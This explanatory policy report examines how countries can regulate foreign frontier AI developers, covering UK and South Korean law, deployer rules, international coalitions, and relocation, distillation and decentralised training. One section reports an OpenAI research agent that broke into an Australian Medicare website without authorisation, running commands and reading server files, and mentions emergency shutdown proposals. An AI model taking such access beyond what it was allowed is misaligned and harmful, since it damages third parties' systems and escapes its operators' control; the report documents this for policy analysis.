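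Alex Sobel, another Labour MP, introduced a bill in September to ban "superintelligent" AI, which it defines as AI that can damage national security by evading the authorities. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says the bill is unlikely to pass because such bills rarely do without government support.

### What British law allows now

Officials can already act against some AI companies under laws written for other purposes. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block its service in Britain. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into the platform X after users made sexualised images of real people with its Grok chatbot. But Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of such images in the separate Grok app, because of how the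 Act treats chatbots. In March, the House of Lords backed a government power to amend the Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content, according to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote*.

The government can also block takeovers of AI companies, and some transfers of their technology, on national security grounds. In 2022, it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Chinese company. In an extreme emergency, ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, perhaps including an order to shut a data centre. Governments have avoided using that law, even during the Covid pandemic. None of these laws requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

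### The Cyber Bill and the "kill switch"

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in early December, would add some powers. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill would make Ofcom the security regulator for data centres of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own work. It would also cover foreign operators that serve customers in Britain. The duties concern protection against attacks, so an operator could meet them while renting servers to a careless developer.

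In October, the government added a clause on AI, and commentators disagree about its reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would let officials inspect developers anywhere in the world, test their models and penalise any developer that refuses. On her reading, a developer could become a "critical supplier" if a British energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information when someone loses control of an AI agent and it causes an incident. Miller sells security software and wants a tougher law, but he wrote after MPs had debated the clause in November. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to reply in writing.

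Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* fits the narrower reading better, because it describes the clause as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Much of the clause's effect will depend on detailed regulations, which the government still has to consult industry on and write.

Ministers have rejected a stronger proposal, made in May by Sobel and other MPs, to let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it, and could have challenged an order in the High Court. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports the government's response that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it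 remained available abroad.

That is a good objection if the aim is to stop a foreign model altogether, but it is weaker if someone is using British servers to run an attack, one of the cases the amendment's supporters had in mind. Cutting off those servers could end the attack, or at least force the attacker to find other servers.

### The Oxford proposal

The frontier AI bill that Caputo and colleagues outlined in 2024 would reach further than the Cyber Bill. It would cover foreign developers whose systems met its test of substantial and foreseeable harm to Britain, even if no British company used those systems. To avoid duplicating other countries' work, British officials would normally rely on safety assurances from foreign regulators and keep their own powers for emergencies. They would also offer free testing to open-weight developers, which might otherwise have little reason to cooperate.

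The weak point is that foreign assurances are scarce. No US federal regulator certifies that a model is safe, and the American government's testers have stopped publishing their reports. Britain could accept a test by AISI instead, but AISI also needs the developer's permission. The word "foreseeable" may cause problems too. Before July 2026, a developer could have argued that nobody expected its test agents to attack third parties, but the break-in at Hugging Face has made that argument much harder to make.

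A foreign developer could still ignore a British order. Britain could fine the developer's London office or block its service, though blocking would also hurt British users. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulation, but Britain has no frontier AI law, so the delayed or withheld releases there must result from other laws or commercial decisions.

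### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so a developer can come under it without an office there. A foreign company must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
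- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of that year

The representative deals with the science ministry on the company's behalf, and the law treats the representative's breaches as the company's own.

The safety duties apply to systems that are trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses, and that also meet conditions on how advanced and risky they are. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor incidents and report the results to the ministry. When the Act took effect, officials said they knew of no system that qualified.

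The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct or stop a violation. But the largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. On the Carnegie Endowment's income estimate, a 100-megawatt AI data centre earns that in roughly four minutes. The ministry can fine a developer that breaks its safety duties only if the developer then disobeys an order. It has also promised to impose no fines for at least the first year, and to investigate only serious cases in that time, such as those involving deaths. The Act therefore gives South Korea a contact person and some information, but very little power to punish companies.

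South Korea's privacy regulator has had more effect. In February 2025, DeepSeek took its app off Korean app stores at the regulator's recommendation, after admitting that it had not fully considered Korean privacy law. The app returned in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. During the suspension, people who already had the app could keep using it, and DeepSeek's open weights stayed online.

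On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry told large platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to Indian users. Companies and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. Even with 1.4 billion people, India found it hard to insist on approval before release, although the ministry had used an advisory of doubtful legal force instead of a statute.

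### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents that the government gave to parliament, describes how the agent first failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. It then turned to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, read parts of its program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

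The Australian government learned of this slowly (dates are Australian):

- 19 June: the agent got into the website.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed a public inbox for reporting security flaws at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- 11 September: Services Australia's staff noticed the email.
- 15 September: they confirmed the flaw and took the website offline.
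- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out.
- 24 September: the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public.

OpenAI caused most of the delay by waiting about four weeks after recording the incident to tell the government. But the government then took nine days to pass the news from Services Australia to the prime minister's office. The agency's head of cybersecurity also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise the break-in without the government's consent, so faster reporting to officials wouldn't necessarily mean faster reporting to the public.

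Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He promised that the company would report future incidents immediately, even if it did not yet have all the facts, and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in training as they work, and that it told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

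Kwon also agreed that the Medicare break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). This makes his promises hard to check. He supported a law requiring companies to report such incidents, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Such a law could punish late reporting, but officials would still have to find incidents themselves or depend on the developer to notice them.

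### What legal remedies does Australia have?

In October, the government was still considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. Australia's criminal code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, and it applies when the effects occur in Australia, even if the offender is abroad. But prosecutors must prove that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. They can't charge an AI agent, and OpenAI describes the episode as an accident. A company can be guilty if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, so prosecutors would have a better case against one that kept running the same kind of test after learning that its agents had broken into websites.

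Australia could also sue for damages. American courts are more willing to enforce a foreign award of damages than a foreign fine, so it might collect from OpenAI in California. It could also sue under the American computer-fraud statute, but would again have to show that the access was intentional. The sums would probably be small, because Australia's main loss was the cost of investigating and closing an outdated website. Privacy law is unlikely to help, since no personal information is known to have leaked.

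A claim against the US government would be harder still. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, Canada had to pay for damage that fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia did to farms in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that a state must not let its territory be used to cause serious injury in another, but Albanese's deputy called the break-in's impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Canada and the United States had also both agreed to the arbitration, and the United States would have little reason to agree to one here.

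### Governing through the companies that use AI

*Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, argues that countries without frontier developers can still govern AI through "deployers", the businesses that adapt models and offer them to customers. These businesses are numerous and local, so officials can fine them without help from abroad. Competitors have a reason to report those that break the rules. Deployers also want safer models and want developers to share the liability, so they may support rules for developers too.

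A government can regulate the organisations that use a developer's technology, as Britain did in 2017. Its privacy regulator ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test a medical app. The ruling was not against DeepMind, but the trust had to change its arrangements with the company. This approach also suits open-weight models, because a government can regulate a local bank that runs a Chinese model without needing authority over anyone in China.

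Rules for deployers could not have prevented the Medicare break-in. No Australian business had adopted the model, so officials had no deployer to inspect, fine or order to stop. Services Australia could only have secured its own website better. Such rules also do little when people use a developer's chatbot directly, because the developer is then also the deployer. Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers can't deal with every risk and that foreign developers are much harder to regulate.

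### Acting together

Smaller countries could form coalitions to write international technical standards. National standards bodies usually have one vote each, so a small country can have more influence there than through its own laws. The EU's AI Act gives such standards some force, because a developer that follows the approved ones is presumed to comply with the Act. But technical committees work slowly, and industry experts do much of the drafting.

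Governments already cooperate on testing. Ten members, including Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States, launched a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. The AI Security Institute now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network can't block a release or require a developer to provide a model.

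The next step would be for countries to accept each other's AI test results. American and EU drug regulators already rely on each other's factory inspections, which saves companies from repeated visits. That works because either regulator can keep a drug off its market. The UK's AISI has the expertise to test models but no power to block their sale. If South Korea and Canada required an AISI test before a model could be sold, a developer that refused to let AISI test its model would lose customers in both countries, and Britain's access would depend less on the US government's goodwill.

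Countries could also pool their markets or, as Hacker and colleagues suggest, their purchases of AI. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 310 million people between them, over two-thirds as many as the EU. A developer that earned $1 billion a year in each country might give up one of these markets to avoid a demanding test, but it would be more reluctant to lose all five. The group would be hard to keep together, because each country's banks and public agencies want new models quickly, and the first government to waive the test would get them sooner. The United States could encourage members to break ranks by offering early access to one at a time.

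Their dependence on American technology makes the threat less convincing. CNAS finds that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the government-backed infrastructure projects it tracks. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose which existing model they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama. Llama's weights are open, so those countries could at least keep running their copies in a dispute. A group that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or memory, at considerable cost to its own companies.

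Britain will seek a wider agreement when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how they manage risks. He has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants leaders to sign the compact in November 2027, but that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham may have to choose between an agreement weak enough for the United States to sign and a stronger one among fewer countries.

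## Can developers escape a rule by moving?

Opponents of strict AI rules often warn that developers will move somewhere more lenient, and that the strict country will lose jobs and tax revenue while the models get built anyway. A developer could move its headquarters, its computing or the place where it first releases a model. Someone in another country could also copy a model's abilities without the developer moving at all. Some of these moves cost far more than others, so the warning is much more plausible for some rules than for others.

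### The theory

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a game with three moves. First, a government regulates an activity on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market or evade the rule by moving the activity abroad while still selling to the same customers. Finally, the government can tolerate the evasion or extend its law to conduct abroad. A lenient country can encourage evasion because it gains jobs and exports while other countries bear much of the harm.

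Google escaped EU copyright law by scanning books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" defence in copyright law. Europeans could still search the results. Lancieri and colleagues think AI training might escape in the same way. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is an open question whether EU copyright law covers training elsewhere.

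They also note that companies rarely go this far, even when their products are digital, partly because they expect governments to extend their laws in response.

### Past threats to leave

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin that September and signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. The threat may still have helped OpenAI, which was lobbying to keep general-purpose models out of the Act's "high-risk" category. The final Act gave those models separate duties.

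The same argument came up in California in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so a company couldn't escape it by moving its head office.

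Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, so nobody found out whether a company would have left. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto to pressure from technology companies, which pointed to the international race in AI. Newsom said the bill regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. A year later he signed SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Their staying is weak evidence against the warning that companies would leave, because SB 53 demands much less than SB 1047 did.

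### What a new headquarters changes

A company's nationality usually depends on where it is incorporated. If a San Francisco developer reincorporated in Singapore, the United States would lose its simplest legal basis for regulating what the parent company does abroad. It would keep its power over the American subsidiary, the data centres and any staff who stayed. SB 53 would still apply because its thresholds concern compute and revenue. American tax law would usually still treat the company as American if the old shareholders owned at least 80 per cent of the new parent.

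Staff are harder to move than a registered office. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, then opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023.

Leaving could also make chips harder to get. The November chip rule exempts American companies, and Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that the exemption extends to their subsidiaries. A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose that exemption. It would also have to get its model weights out of the country, and the June order against Anthropic, issued on a Friday evening, showed that the Commerce Department can require a licence for that.

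A Chinese developer has more to gain from moving, because several American chip restrictions apply to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. But the US government can also restrict a company by name. In November 2026, it put Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company accused of diverting chips, on a list of companies whose licence applications it refuses by default.

### Manus

The best recent test of whether a company can escape a rule by moving is Manus, which sells an AI agent that runs on other companies' models. It had no large data centres to leave behind, so it could move more easily than a frontier developer.

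The Business Times' *Beijing looms large over Singapore-based Manus' deal with Meta* (2026) reports that Manus's parent company moved from China to Singapore in mid-2025, taking its core team and cutting most of its staff in China. A few months earlier, an investment led by the American firm Benchmark had reportedly drawn scrutiny in Washington. According to Small's *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (2026), founders and investors hoped that such moves, known as "Singapore-washing", would avoid interference from both Beijing and Washington.

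On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for over $2 billion. China opened a review ten days later, although the buyer was American and the seller Singaporean. Dai Menghao, a lawyer in Shanghai, told The Business Times that China's claim rested on the Chinese origins of the technology. An adviser to the commerce ministry said a key question was when and how that technology had left China.

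On 27 April 2026, Beijing ordered the companies to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, and they did. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reports that Tencent and other original shareholders bought Manus back from Meta. The company resumed independent operations on 1 September, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026). In October, it raised over $500 million. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) cites earlier press reports that valued it at $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay. Manus is still based in Singapore but is now hiring teams to make products for the Chinese market.

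Beijing could still put pressure on the people and companies involved. It reportedly stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026), though both appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September. Some of the original investors were Chinese. Meta also had revenue at risk, having earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024.

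In ChinaTalk's view, the October export rules turn the Manus decision into a general policy, because they treat giving a foreigner control of listed Chinese technology as an export. On that reading, a company that had already moved abroad would still need Beijing's permission to sell itself. Founders who leave China before developing anything valuable may still escape the rules, since Beijing's claim depends on the technology having come from China.

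### Rebuilding a gigawatt abroad

Moving a frontier developer's computing is expensive and slow. Replacing a site the size of New Carlisle would cost about $39 billion by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. Even in the United Arab Emirates, the fastest country in the Carnegie estimates, a developer that decided to leave in January 2027 would be unlikely to have a gigawatt of computing running before the end of 2028.

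Moving the old servers would save much of the money, but the chips might need export licences and would earn nothing in transit. If income rises in proportion to size, the Carnegie figures suggest that a gigawatt site would lose nearly $2 billion a month while out of use. Developers that rent their computing, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would also have to end or wait out their contracts.

A developer can, however, keep its existing site and build or rent its next one elsewhere, which costs little extra because it needed more computing anyway. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the chips in use at the end of that year were new. A country that drove away only new sites could lose most of its share within a few years. This is the strongest version of the warning about computing, although most of the chips in those new sites would still be American.

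### Training on scattered machines

A developer could also spread one training run over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from volunteers who train a model together over the internet. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, and Microsoft built its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin to work on the same run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that companies could train frontier models this way in places where no single site can get enough power.

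Splitting a training run across countries does little to free a company from regulation. If its sites are in three countries, three governments can each inspect part of the run, and the company's home government can still give orders to its managers.

Training on volunteers' machines is harder to regulate because no one owns all the machines. It is also harder to do, because home internet connections are too slow for the constant exchange of results that training usually requires. Newer methods let each machine work longer on its own or compress what it sends. *Agora* (2026) describes a 2026 run in which 330 volunteer machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 2.6 × 10²² operations. California's threshold of 10²⁶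 is nearly 4,000 times higher.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes what appears to be the largest training run by volunteers over the internet, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on roughly a trillion tokens. The model performed about as well as conventionally trained models of similar size, though the comparison was not fully controlled. Its training used less than 1/200 of the compute needed to reach California's threshold and less than 1/20 of that needed to reach the EU's. In a comparison that did not include Covenant-72B, Epoch AI found that the largest internet-trained models had used about 1,000 times less compute than xAI's Grok 4. Volunteers can therefore train useful models that no frontier rule covers, but nobody has shown that they can train a frontier model.

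### Releasing somewhere else first

When local sales trigger a rule, the cheapest way for a developer to avoid it is to release first somewhere else. The staff and servers can stay where they are, and a short delay in the local launch loses few sales. Companies that withdraw from a large market may soon want to return. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, and restored it four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check.

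Staying out of a market doesn't prevent harm there, as the Medicare break-in showed.

### Kimi K3 and distillation

Rules can also fail to contain a capability because another developer copies it through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Only those answers cross the border, while the stronger model's weights stay on the servers where it runs.

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On Moonshot's own tests, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Fortune (2026) reports that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, hadn't expected a Chinese model to get this close for another six months.

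Six days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model" (quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*). He said the company had built a platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation.

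The timing also raises doubts about Kratsios's claim. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV said Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, before Fable 5 came out. This is unconfirmed, but the public dates support part of the objection. Fable 5 was available for three days in June before Anthropic suspended it, and then for about two weeks in July before K3's launch. That is too little time to build a model of K3's size, though it could be enough to improve one in the last stage of training.

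The evidence is stronger that K3 learned something from Claude models in general. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. K3 could have picked this up from older Claude models or from Claude's writing on public websites. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using fake accounts for over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot probably did train on some of Claude's answers, but the public evidence doesn't show that Fable 5 was the source or that K3's abilities depended on it.

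Distillation also can't replace most of the computing. If each of those 3.4 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, Moonshot would have got 3.4 billion tokens, while developers pretrain large models on trillions. Distillation is valuable because each answer demonstrates a skill the weaker model lacks. That helps developers with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

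Developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts. According to The Business Times, one unnamed source told Reuters that such safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. One developer's precautions therefore achieve less if its competitors don't take them too.

Publishing a model's weights makes its capabilities more widely available. Moonshot had to stop accepting new users days after launching K3 because it ran out of computing power. By publishing the weights, it could let companies with more chips, including American companies, run the model for their own customers.

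### Which rules follow the developer

The theory of regulatory competition only partly fits frontier AI. It assumes that companies can serve customers from abroad, which is true of hosted models, and governments do compete for AI investment. But the theory also assumes that moving production is fairly cheap and that the government of the country a company is leaving lets it go. Computing on this scale is expensive to move, and the US and Chinese governments can both restrict the transfer of technology. Laws that cover foreign companies, which Lancieri and colleagues call the exception, are common in AI. The EU, South Korea and New York all have them.

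| What the rule depends on | How a developer could avoid it | What makes that difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A local headquarters | Reincorporate abroad | Staff, assets and customers that stay behind |
| Training on local servers | Put the next site abroad | Building time and chip licences |
| First release in the country | Release elsewhere first | Lost sales |
| Sales to local users | Leave the market | Losing all its income there |
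| Effects in the country | Keep its assets out of reach | Loss of local business, and courts elsewhere that may help |
| Use of controlled chips or technology | Find substitutes | The small supply of competing chips |

If a safety rule applies only to models trained locally, developers can easily avoid it over a few years by building new sites elsewhere. A rule that applies to every large developer with local customers is much harder to avoid, wherever the developer trains its models, and works best in a market too valuable to leave. Such a rule can also cover training and internal use, but the government may have trouble checking whether a foreign developer complies.

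None of these rules stops a developer elsewhere from reaching the same capability. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates, according to NDTV, that leading Chinese open-weight models now match closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If a country delays its own developers for longer than that, a foreign model with similar abilities may already be available to download. A shorter delay could still be worthwhile if defenders used the time to fix the software that such a model would be used to attack.
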